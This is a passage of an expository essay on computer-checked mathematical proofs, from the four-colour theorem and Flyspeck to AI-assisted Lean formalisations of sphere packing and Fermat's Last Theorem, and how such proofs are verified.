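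The programs have to cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which they sort into groups small enough to handle. All the checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. Readers can verify the algorithms as ordinary mathematics, compare the C++ code with the pseudocode, and then run the code. Inoue and colleagues also used Google's Gemini to look for mistakes, but they don't treat its approval as a guarantee. They say there is no formal proof because the computation is so large that it needs a fast language such as C++, and no proof assistant has an accepted formal account of C++ and its libraries.

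So a reader of the 2026 proof has to trust roughly what a reader in 1997 did, but without the years of independent reprogramming. An error would affect the claim that there are always many reducible configurations, and with it the guaranteed speed. It would not put the four-colour theorem in doubt, because Gonthier's proof does not depend on the 2026 proof. Nor could it make anyone accept an invalid colouring, since anyone can check a colouring by looking at each border.

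### Certificates for exhaustive searches

A finished colouring is a simple example of a certificate, which is data that lets someone check an answer without trusting the person or program that produced it. Checking the answer usually takes far less work than finding it. It is harder to produce a certificate showing that no solution exists.

For example, the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for settling whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts that such a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

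Heule and colleagues turned the question into a logic puzzle. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number is in one part and false if it is in the other, and each triple adds the condition that its three variables are neither all true nor all false. A program then split the puzzle into a million cases and searched them on 800 cores for about two days. Anyone can check the division up to 7,824 by going through the triples. For 7,825, the solver had to record why every case failed. The record, which came to almost 200 terabytes, is a list of extra conditions that ends in a contradiction. For each condition, a simple test confirms that adding it could not make a solvable puzzle unsolvable. Heule and colleagues published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes from which anyone can rebuild the full record.

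The solver is large and heavily optimised, but nobody has to trust it if a much simpler program accepts the record. That program can have a formal proof of correctness. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports regenerating the proof in 508 days of processor time and running a checker of this kind on all million cases, which took 2,608 days. Checking took about five times as long as searching, but it left much less to trust, mainly the translation of the question into the puzzle, which is short enough for a person to read.

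### Does a proof nobody can survey make mathematics empirical?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematical knowledge is. Mathematicians can normally survey a proof, which means working through it and seeing that the conclusion follows. Nobody can survey the 1976 proof, so anyone who believes the theorem because of it must also assume that the computer is reliable. Tymoczko held that people can know this only from experience, because it is a claim about a piece of scientific equipment. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), he concluded that we do know the theorem, but only empirically, much as we know the result of an experiment.

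Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that mathematics had always been empirical in this sense, so Appel and Haken had done nothing philosophically new. The history of the theorem supports their view. Believing a proof on paper means assuming that its readers made no mistakes, and experience shows that readers do make them. Kempe's proof was easy to survey, yet nobody pointed out its error for 11 years. The error Schmidt found in Appel and Haken's proof was in the part that people could survey.

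Tymoczko's premise also combines two claims, that the programming is correct and that the hardware has no defects, as a layout of the argument in *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* shows. The first claim is mathematical, and Gonthier has since proved it for his own programs. The second is still empirical, but it can be tested by running the proof on different machines. The physicist Oscar Lanford, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), set a stricter rule, under which a person must prove the program correct and also understand how the computer rounds numbers and how its operating system works. Rounding is not an issue here, since the 1997 programs use only whole numbers. Few people could meet the rest of Lanford's rule, but few understand their own memory that well either.

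Tymoczko was right that a proof nobody can survey lacks something, but it mostly lacks an explanation. According to *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014), Paul Erdős wrote in 1991 that he would be much happier with a computer-free proof but accepted Appel and Haken's, since "beggars cannot be choosers". Carsten Thomassen, who helped write the 2026 proof, told Quanta that he still wants one without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

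## Writing a proof a computer can check: the Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales began a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture because the referees of his original proof gave up before they had finished checking it. He had a more pressing reason than Gonthier, who formalized the four-colour theorem when most mathematicians already believed it.

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. This arrangement, the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 0.7405. The packing divides into cubes with a ball centred on each corner and on the middle of each face. An eighth of each corner ball and half of each face ball lie inside the cube, which makes four balls. If the balls have radius 1, they touch along the diagonal of a face, so the diagonal is 4 long and the side is 2√2. The four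 balls have a volume of 16π/3 and the cube has a volume of 16√2, so the balls fill π/√18 of the cube.

Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that no packing whose centres form a regular grid can be denser than Kepler's. Irregular packings are harder to rule out. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed a proof that covered them, but Hales published counterexamples to Hsiang's work in 1994. Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998.

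### From infinitely many balls to a finite list

A packing can be denser than Kepler's in one place. If twelve balls touch a thirteenth at the corners of a regular icosahedron, the region closer to the central ball than to any other is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball fills about 75.5 percent of it. But regular dodecahedra can't fill space without gaps, so a packing that gains density here loses some nearby. A proof has to show that the losses always offset the gains.

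Hales and Ferguson cut space into pieces in a way that depends on the packing, and chose the pieces so that losses near a ball count against its gains. A bound on one ball and its close neighbours then implies the bound for the whole packing. Hales later simplified this step. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the revised version, which gives each neighbour of a chosen ball a weight. The weight is 1 if the two balls touch, falls steadily as their centres move apart, and reaches 0 when the centres are 2.52 ball radii apart. The weights never add up to more than 12, and they total exactly 12 in Kepler's packing, where each ball touches 12 others. It is enough to consider 15 neighbours, which turns a question about infinitely many balls into one about 16.

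Sixteen balls can still sit in infinitely many positions, so Hales recorded only which neighbours are close to each other, using a graph with a dot for each neighbour and lines between nearby ones. He assumed that some cluster breaks the bound. The graph of such a cluster would have to meet a long list of conditions, and Hales called the graphs that meet them "tame". A Java program listed 5,128 candidates.

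Hales had to show that no real balls could produce any of the graphs on the list. The distances, angles and volumes in a cluster depend on one another through complicated formulas, which he replaced with simple linear inequalities. Hales and colleagues illustrate the method with a number x that has to satisfy x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. They replace x² with a new variable y and keep only the fact that y is at least 4. Then x + y must be at least 6 and at most 3, which is impossible, so no such x exists. If the looser conditions contradict each other, the original ones do too. A computer can quickly test a set of linear inequalities for contradictions by solving a linear program. The original proof needed around 100,000 of these programs.

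The linear inequalities come from about a thousand nonlinear ones, which, for example, put an upper limit on a volume when certain distances lie in a given range. Most have up to six variables, because a tetrahedron has six edges. Each has to hold at every point of a box-shaped region, which testing individual points can't prove, so Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers.

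Suppose you want to prove that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over that range arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't rule out negative values. You can get tighter bounds by cutting the interval into smaller pieces, or by starting from the middle. At x = 1.5 the function is about 0.517, and limits on its slope and curvature show that it stays within 0.409 of that value everywhere between 1 and 2, so it is at least 0.108. The programs did this for functions of several variables, cutting each box into smaller ones until the bounds were tight enough to settle the question on every piece.

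The written proof was about 300 pages long. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) report in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* that Hales's code had more than 50,000 lines in Java, C++, Mathematica and other languages. Ferguson wrote another 137,000 lines of C, though he copied many of them from one program to another. The 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem used fewer than 3,000 lines of code. Hales's programs switched the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places, and each switch affected every later calculation until the next one, so a reader could not check one part of the code without knowing what had run before it.

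### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, assigned twelve referees to the proof. They did most of the work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest and ran some computer experiments of their own. Every specific claim they checked in detail was essentially correct. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the review dragged on until the referees were exhausted and quit.

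Gábor Fejes Tóth, who headed the panel of referees, reported in 2003 that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The referees used this figure, which they had not calculated, to express how much they trusted the overall strategy after many spot checks had found no serious problems.

Spot checks are weak evidence for a proof of this kind, because the proof needs every one of its inequalities to be true. Suppose one of a thousand inequalities were false and the referees had checked 300 at random. They would have had a 70 percent chance of missing it. Such an error might well have been repairable, though.

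The *Annals* published a shorter version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it. The *Annals* editors also adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs that lets referees examine what the authors did to eliminate or reduce errors instead of reading the code line by line. The policy accurately described what referees can do, and it left the authors largely responsible for checking the calculations.

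### Rebuilding the proof for a machine

In January 2003, before his original proof was published, Hales announced a project to write a formal proof, partly, as he says, "in an effort to bypass the referees". He called it Flyspeck, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The team finished in August 2014 after an estimated 20 work-years and published its official account in a journal in 2017.

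The team formalized a revised version of the 1998 proof. When Hales spelled out the original's geometry in full, the text grew to nearly 600 pages and he feared that it would reach 1,000. Then in 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to cut up space. It needed more cases and longer calculations but a much shorter text, and Hales rewrote the proof around it. He also replaced ordinary graphs with the permutations that Gonthier had used for the four-colour theorem. Until shortly before the end, he concluded each week that improving the mathematics would help more than formalizing it.

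The result was a blueprint, a detailed human-readable plan for formalizing a proof, which Hales published as a book in 2012. It states every assumption explicitly, breaks long arguments into short lemmas, and keeps the chapters as independent as possible. Contributors in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi could each take a lemma and prove it in their own style. Once the proof assistant accepted a proof, others could use the lemma without reading the proof. Each lemma had a random seven-letter code that appeared in both the book and the formal files, so that people could still match the two after either changed. For instance, OUIJTWY labels the fact that the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to 90 degrees.

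The team wrote most of the proof in the proof assistant HOL Light. The list of tame graphs is in another proof assistant, Isabelle, which can run a program much faster than HOL Light and use the result as a theorem. Isabelle checked about two billion graphs in a few hours and found 18,762 tame ones. The number is larger than in 1998 because the new proof defines tameness differently.

To check the linear programs, the team used ordinary software outside HOL Light to find a way to multiply and add the inequalities so that all the variables cancel and leave a false inequality, such as 0 ≤ −0.2974. This combination served as a certificate, so HOL Light only had to redo the arithmetic. It checked 43,078 linear programs this way in about 15 hours.

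The nonlinear inequalities were the slowest part. HOL Light proves every addition and multiplication as a small theorem, so Alexey Solovyev, who did most of this work, built large arithmetic tables inside it to save steps. The team split the inequalities into more than 23,000 smaller ones, and checking them took about 5,000 processor-hours in the summer of 2014. The same checks in ordinary computer arithmetic had taken about 10 hours, so the formal version took roughly 500 times as long. That October, a second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands gave identical results.

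### What the formal proof caught, and what it left to trust

The team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The published proof had 0.2274 in one place where it should have had 0.02274. In another, Hales had used a bound he had not proved, and the repair needed new computer calculations. A bug in the original Java program had done no harm in 1998, but it made the program miss two graphs in an early draft of the blueprint.

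The most serious error was in the most technical part of the argument. Hales had assumed he could treat certain regions as simple polygons without loss of generality, but his justification was incomplete. He found the gap while preparing the blueprint, after the proof had been published, and closed it with a new argument of about a dozen pages. The referees had missed this gap in their spot checks, but they had been right about the theorem, since none of the errors threatened the conjecture itself.

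The team formalized the revised proof, so nobody has verified the 1998 text and programs. This makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true.

That person does have to check the formal statement, which the team kept as simple as possible by counting balls, so that it needs no theory of volume. For every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. Dividing by r³ shows that the balls fill at most about π/√18 + c/r of the sphere, and c/r approaches zero as the sphere grows. The team also proved a short list of facts about the terms in the statement, such as square roots, π and distance, so that readers could see that each had its usual meaning.

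HOL Light takes the classification of tame graphs as an assumption, in a statement that someone translated by hand from Isabelle. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project, although it required only careful copying and no mathematical reasoning. Readers also have to trust the two proof assistants and a modified version of HOL Light that combined the inequalities from many separate runs. To reduce the risk of an error in the proof assistants, Mark Adams replayed the main part of the proof in another program, HOL Zero.

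At least three parties have run every part of the verification: the team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Earlier referees had spent years reading the original proof without being able to certify it. The later referee could run the whole formal proof, then concentrate on checking the definitions and how the parts fit together.

### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor of a formal proof is its length divided by the length of the ordinary proof. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who created Automath, an early proof language, in 1967. Flyspeck has about 500,000 lines of formal proof for a 300-page text. Assuming 40 lines per page, the text has 12,000 lines, so the factor is about 42.

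This figure is rough because some of the formal lines verify calculations that the text only describes, which raises the factor, and because a line of code does not contain the same amount of mathematics as a line of print. Labour is a more useful comparison. Twenty work-years for 300 pages is about three weeks a page, whereas Hales estimated in 2008 that a page of textbook mathematics would take one week.

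### Dimensions 8 and 24

The next sphere-packing theorems to get formal proofs had much shorter ordinary proofs. They concern balls in spaces with more than three dimensions, where a point has more than three coordinates. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest packing in dimension 8 is E8, which fills π⁴/384 of space, or about 0.254. Within days she and four colleagues used similar methods to prove that the Leech lattice is the densest packing in dimension 24. *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (Cohn, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) is only 17 pages long.

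These proofs avoid long lists of cases because a single well-chosen function can limit the density of every packing, as Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed in 2003. Let f be a function that is zero or negative at every point at distance 1 or more from the origin, and whose Fourier transform (its breakdown into waves) is never negative. Let the centres of a packing form a regular grid, with one at the origin and no two closer than 1.

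The sum of f over all the centres is at most f(0), because every term except the one at the origin is zero or negative. By a classical formula, Poisson summation, this sum also equals the sum of f's Fourier transform over a related grid, divided by the volume of space per centre. None of the transform's terms is negative, so the total is at least the transform's value at the origin divided by that volume. The number of centres per unit of volume is therefore at most f(0) divided by the transform's value at the origin, which limits the density. Cohn and Elkies proved the same limit for irregular packings. Viazovska found a function for which the limit in dimension 8 is exactly the density of E8.

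Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began formalizing the dimension-8 proof in Lean in early 2024. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint. Others joined and changed it, for instance by replacing her proof of the final inequalities with a more algebraic one by Seewoo Lee. In June 2025 they opened the project to volunteers, and that autumn they began accepting contributions from AI companies. One of these companies was Math, Inc., whose system Gauss translates ordinary proofs into formal ones, a process called autoformalization. The company filled 30 gaps in the project and then stopped communicating.

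According to the Sphere Packing Project's own history, Math, Inc.'s chief executive met Hariharan on 30 January 2026 and told him that Gauss had finished dimension 8. It had taken five days. *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (Math, Inc., 2026) reports that the team had expected to need about six more months. Gauss then did dimension 24 in two weeks. This time it had no blueprint and worked from the published paper, looking up other literature as needed, although it could build on the dimension-8 result.

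People had written the definitions and the main theorem for dimension 8 before Gauss finished the proof. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) give the statement in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*:

```
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The left side is the largest density that any packing in eight dimensions can have, and the right side is the density of E8. To check that the equation states Viazovska's theorem, a reader has to understand a few short definitions. For example, a packing is a set of centres together with a positive distance, where any two centres are at least that far apart.

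The team therefore had to make sure that Gauss had proved this statement and not an altered one, which they could do without following Gauss's reasoning. They confirmed that none of the definitions had changed and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and they looked for code that might tamper with Lean itself. David Renshaw, an engineer who had contributed to the project, made further checks by hand and ran lean4checker, a separate tool that puts a finished proof through Lean's kernel again.

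Gauss's five days can't fairly be compared with Flyspeck's 20 work-years, because Gauss started from nearly two years of human work, including about 20,000 lines of Lean, and the theorem involves no large calculations. Dimension 24 is better evidence of what the system could do alone. Gauss wrote around 120,000 lines for it, according to Scientific American, which gives a de Bruijn factor of about 175 if the 17-page paper has 40 lines a page. The factor is high partly because the paper leaves so much to its references, and Gauss had to prove what Lean's library lacked. The style of AI-written proofs is probably another reason. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much space proofs save by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. Proofs by OpenAI's systems achieved 31 percent of the possible saving, compared with 73 percent for proofs in Mathlib.

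Gauss's code for dimension 8 had similar faults. It proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 as separate results and contained repetition, and some proofs ran to hundreds of lines. Cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it. Hariharan and colleagues were still working out how closely it followed the blueprint. As with Flyspeck, the formal proof shows that the theorem is true but does not confirm every step of the published argument.

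The team's reaction was mixed. Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral supervisor, thinks that a formal proof of Viazovska's theorem is "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody doubted the theorem. Avigad (2026) explains in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that the participants wanted to understand Viazovska's work better and build a library for later projects. They worried that nobody would improve the code once the company had declared the job done. The company agreed to share the credit and help with the revision.

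Flyspeck was more useful as a check, because the referees had left real doubt about Hales's calculations. It too was hard to reuse, because the project team had mostly proved lemmas in the narrow form they needed. Nobody has yet moved the whole proof into one proof assistant. In June 2026, Lean's page *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* still listed proving the conjecture in Lean as an open challenge.

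## Errors in the literature and the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Few mathematicians doubted Fermat's Last Theorem when Kevin Buzzard set out to formalize its proof in Lean. The repaired proof had been in print since 1995, and others had simplified and taught it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard says he was 99.9 percent sure of the proof and most number theorists were 100 percent sure. He was less comfortable about the surrounding literature, including the many earlier papers that the proof draws on. A formal proof has to include all of that material or list what it assumes.

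### From a counterexample to a contradiction

It is enough to prove the theorem for exponent 4 and for odd prime exponents. A solution with exponent 35, for example, gives a solution with exponent 5, because a³⁵ is the fifth power of a⁷. Fermat proved the case of exponent 4. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for positive whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor and some prime p of at least 5.

These numbers define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve after Gerhard Frey. Every elliptic curve has a discriminant, a number whose prime factors are the primes at which the curve degenerates. With a, b and c in a suitable order, the discriminant of the Frey curve is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸. The exponent of each odd prime in its factorization is therefore a multiple of p, which would be very strange for an elliptic curve.

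You can add two points on an elliptic curve to get a third. Over the complex numbers, there are p² points that give zero when you add p copies of the same point. Their coordinates are algebraic numbers, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute these points. A theorem Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s implies that this action is irreducible on the Frey curve, meaning that no group of just p of these points is mapped to itself by all the symmetries.

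Wiles's part of the argument shows that the Frey curve is modular, which means that the numbers of solutions of its equation modulo each prime give the coefficients of a modular form. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that measures how much symmetry it lacks, and the level here is the product of the primes that divide abc. Kenneth Ribet proved that, because the shuffling is irreducible and the odd primes occur in the discriminant in that strange way, one can remove every odd prime from the level, leaving a modular form of level 2. But no modular form of the required kind has level 2, so neither the Frey curve nor the solution it came from can exist.

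Wiles's proof of modularity starts with the points on the curve that give zero when tripled. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had shown that if the shuffling of these points is irreducible, it comes from a modular form. The comparison of two algebraic objects, which Wiles and Taylor eventually completed, then extends the match to the whole curve. If the shuffling at 3 is unsuitable, Wiles uses the prime 5 instead. He finds a second curve with the same shuffling at 5 and a suitable one at 3, proves that the second curve is modular, and uses the shared shuffling at 5 to show that the first is too.

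### The Imperial College project

Buzzard launched a public project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London in April 2024, with a seminar talk, Buzzard (2024), *On the ingredients for Fermat*. A British research council gave him £1 million over five years, starting that October. The project follows a modern variant of the original proof. Richard Taylor planned almost all of this route in discussions with Buzzard, according to the project's own description, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*.

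Buzzard promised the council only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In his slides *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he compares this to formalizing the papers of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles, about 150 pages, but not their references. The project would assume Mazur's theorem, for instance.

The project also aimed to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib so that other people could use them. Buzzard and several collaborators spent most of 2025 proving that a certain space of functions is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians already knew this in the 1960s, so Buzzard could have assumed it, but he wanted the definitions behind the proof to go into Mathlib.

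### A mistake from 1965

Formalizing old results can also expose errors in their proofs. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025), a talk abstract, lists holes found in some old mathematics among the unexpected consequences of formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The best-known example is in the foundations of crystalline cohomology, one of the tools that Wiles and his collaborators used. It attaches algebraic invariants to shapes defined by equations modulo a prime p.

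Crystalline cohomology needs a substitute for the expressions xⁿ/n! that appear throughout calculus, because p! is zero modulo p and you can't divide by it. A divided power structure supplies, for each n, a function that behaves as xⁿ/n! would, even where the division isn't defined. Sometimes the division is possible. When p is 2, for example, 2⁴/4! is 16/24, or 2/3, which has no factor of 2 in its denominator.

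Mathematicians also want the most general system with this structure, called the universal divided power algebra. In the simplest case it consists of combinations of symbols T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, where Tₙ stands for Tⁿ/n!. Multiplying two symbols gives a whole-number multiple of another, so T₁ × T₁ = 2T₂ and T₁ × T₂ = 3T₃. Such a system is easy to define, but proving that its elements have divided powers is hard. You can check one case for T₂ by hand, since squaring T²/2 and dividing by 2 gives T⁴/8, which is 3T₄. Norbert Roby published a general proof in 1965.

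In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir found a mistake in Roby's proof while translating it into Lean. The mistake is in Lemma 8, where Roby misquotes a fact about changing the ring that the coefficients come from (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025, *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*). The correct statement is that you get the same algebra whether you change the ring before or after building it.

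Readers can easily miss a misquotation of this kind. On paper, mathematicians often treat two objects as equal when they are only equivalent, and they leave out the map that links them. Lean treats the objects as different until someone supplies the map, and it won't apply a theorem to an object that the theorem doesn't cover. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández count this "invisible mathematics" among the main difficulties of *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025), the first formal treatment of the subject in any proof assistant.

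Half a century of research rests on Roby's theorem, but experts had good reasons to expect that the theorem was true despite its faulty proof. Mathematicians had used crystalline cohomology heavily and compared it with other theories, so somebody would probably have noticed a contradiction if its foundation were false. This is only moderately strong evidence, since several groups had used Voevodsky's false lemma for years without noticing the error. The better reason was that Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already sketched a different proof in a textbook, without using the faulty lemma.

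The repair was quick on paper but is much slower in Lean, because the textbook summarizes in 15 pages constructions whose full details take up more than 100 pages of research. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández had written around 10,500 lines by December 2025 but had not finished. They point out that specialists mostly use the universal algebra as a black box, which helps explain why nobody had caught the mistake in 59 years.

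### Eleven days in August

Claude produced its complete formal proof while Buzzard's project was still under way. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for formalization, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents (copies of Claude working in parallel) soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Still, about 7 percent of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, comes from these attempts.

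Peng's team then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a Columbia research lab, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each statement has its own "card" in the tree. An agent can prove a statement by assuming others, called its children, which may not have proofs yet. Lean checks only that the children imply the parent, so one agent could deduce Fermat's Last Theorem from the theorems of Wiles and Ribet while others were still proving those. The tree serves as a blueprint, but the agents wrote it as they went along. Each card also describes its statement in ordinary language, so agents could search for a result before trying to prove it.

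The run started on 7 August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline, with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. Their forecasts were far too cautious. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening. At 10:01 pm on 17 August they proved the last open statement, and Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

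Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught a number of false ones. Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false statement, so these mistakes could not have made the final theorem wrong. But they could have wasted a lot of work, because an agent can correctly deduce a parent statement from a false child, which nobody can prove.

One of these lemmas nearly got through about 90 minutes before the end. Roughly, it stated that two maps are equal if they agree after all their values are multiplied by a number r. This is true of maps that respect addition, but the lemma also allowed maps that don't. If P is a nonzero point that gives zero when multiplied by r, adding P to every value of a map produces a different map, but the two agree after multiplication by r. The agent that reviewed the lemma had approved it, and withdrew its approval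 when another agent objected. That morning, an agent had rejected another lemma that had already passed one review, after finding a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only argued about.

During the run, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally set priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", or offered encouragement. They wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. But Claude started from a great deal of human work. It followed a 1995 account of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, took the opening steps from the Imperial project's blueprint, and built on Mathlib. It also adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and from an earlier formal proof for regular primes.

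Buzzard notes on the Xena blog that Claude's argument with the Frey curve works only when the exponent p is at least 17. The earlier proof for regular primes covers the remaining odd prime exponents, since the smallest irregular prime is 37.

### Checking the result

Prove2Me checks each card separately, so a statement marked "proved" there may not have a complete proof. For example, two statements could each have a valid proof that assumes the other, and then neither would be proved. Someone has to confirm that the tree contains no such circle and that every branch ends in a statement with a complete proof. About 25 minutes after the last card closed, one of the agents told the project's readers that until this recheck was done, the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

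The next morning, working outside the platform, Peng's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems in the tree, and the day after that it built them as a single Lean project. The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly Lean's three standard axioms. The team then ran two outside checkers, Comparator and nanoda. Comparator confirmed that the proof establishes the intended formal statement and ran it through Lean's kernel again. Nanoda, a separately written version of the kernel, also accepted the whole proof. Buzzard compiled the released code and ran Comparator himself, with the same result.

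*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the formal statement, which takes four lines of Lean. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ whenever n is at least 3 and a, b and c are all greater than 0. It mentions only natural numbers, addition and powers, which makes the result much easier to trust than the size of the proof suggests. The agents had to define modular curves, Galois representations and many other difficult objects, but an error in one of those definitions can't weaken the theorem, because the final statement uses none of them. For example, if they had defined "modular" so loosely that every curve counted as modular, Wiles's step would have become trivial, but Ribet's step, which uses modularity, would have been impossible to prove.

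Checking the formal proof still takes a large computer. The proof has 13 million lines in 60,474 files, or about 10.5 million lines without the generated boilerplate. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores with 512 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard found that this is nearly 20 times as long as building Mathlib takes.

The formal proof derives Fermat's Last Theorem from the axioms without taking any paper on trust. Buzzard thinks mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" new about the theorem from this, since they already believed it. He finds it far more significant that a system can formalize thousands of pages of research literature in 11 days. The cost is probably falling as well. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three ordinary Claude subscriptions to formalize Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes, which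 took three days.

### Whether the older papers are right

As with Flyspeck, a formal proof of the theorem does not show that the papers behind it are correct. The agents proved what they needed, which was often less than the theorem in the paper. Their versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles and of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem are all special cases. According to the documentation, none "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". If Ribet's 1990 paper had an error in a case that never arises for a Frey curve, the formal proof would not have revealed it.

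The agents didn't always follow the usually cited argument, either. On the sixth day a human reviewer remarked that the proof had not used Mazur's 1978 argument, the usual reference for this step. One agent checked the finished statements and agreed that the proof used an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper instead. Nobody had chosen to avoid the 1978 paper. If it had contained a mistake, the agents would have avoided it without knowing.

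To learn about the papers themselves, someone has to compare them with the code. Asher used AI agents to do this for selected results. One agent compared statements in a paper with the Lean version and reported the differences, and a second checked the report against both and challenged it. Some differences were real, such as Lean versions that covered only Frey curves or used other definitions, but none revealed an error in the literature or the Lean code. The second agent corrected some of the first one's findings, so a list of suspected discrepancies from a single AI reader needs checking before anyone acts on it.

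The same problem would arise on a larger scale if AI systems searched the whole literature for errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 percent of papers contain a serious error, the rate in Voevodsky's papers, and that an AI reader catches 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound papers. Among 1,000 papers, it would flag 24 that are wrong and 97 that are right. About four out of five flagged papers would be sound, and experts would have to work out which ones. An error is much easier to confirm if the AI provides a counterexample, like the one that disproved the lemma on the last day of Claude's run.

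Formalizing a paper can also raise false alarms, when the person or system doing it leaves out too much. But once the formal proof of the paper's theorem is complete, there is no reason left to doubt it. Buzzard expects this to be most useful in the Langlands program, a large area of number theory in which some papers assume results that are "known to the experts" but may never have appeared in print. A formal proof would show exactly what those papers assume.

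### Reusing the code, and the human project

Buzzard told Anthropic that the proof shows AI-written formal mathematics is now robust enough to build on, because its later layers rest on earlier ones. The agents did build on one another's results for 11 days, but others would find it much harder to build on the proof. About two weeks after the run, Peng's team asked Claude how its proof compared with the Imperial project and what would keep it out of Mathlib, and Claude answered bluntly.

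About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The agents proved each card in isolation and often restated what they needed instead of sharing it. The published code has no comments because the team removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. The code is also fragile, and the team had to repair 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files individually when it moved to a newer version of Lean. Mathlib's reviewers, who already had more than 2,600 proposed additions waiting, require contributors to understand everything they submit, including anything an AI system wrote.

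None of this makes the theorem less certain, but anyone who wants to formalize the next theorem in the same field may have to define modular curves again. Avigad and colleagues, who include Buzzard, support formalizing all of mathematics but warn that doing it in a hurry would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources. Claude suggested that people could rewrite the useful parts for Mathlib, using the agents' files as a reference rather than copying them.

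That is close to what the Imperial project was already doing, and Buzzard is continuing it. Anthropic's proof goes further than the one he promised the research council, which would have assumed the results of the 1980s. But he also promised to add the basic objects to Mathlib and to write an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document, and Claude formalized the older proof. His funding runs until September 2029.

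## A disputed step: Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. Anyone trying to formalize it would lack the advantage of the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which worked from a proof that specialists had understood for thirty years. The dispute over Mochizuki's proof comes down to one step in the third of his four papers.

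### What the conjecture claims

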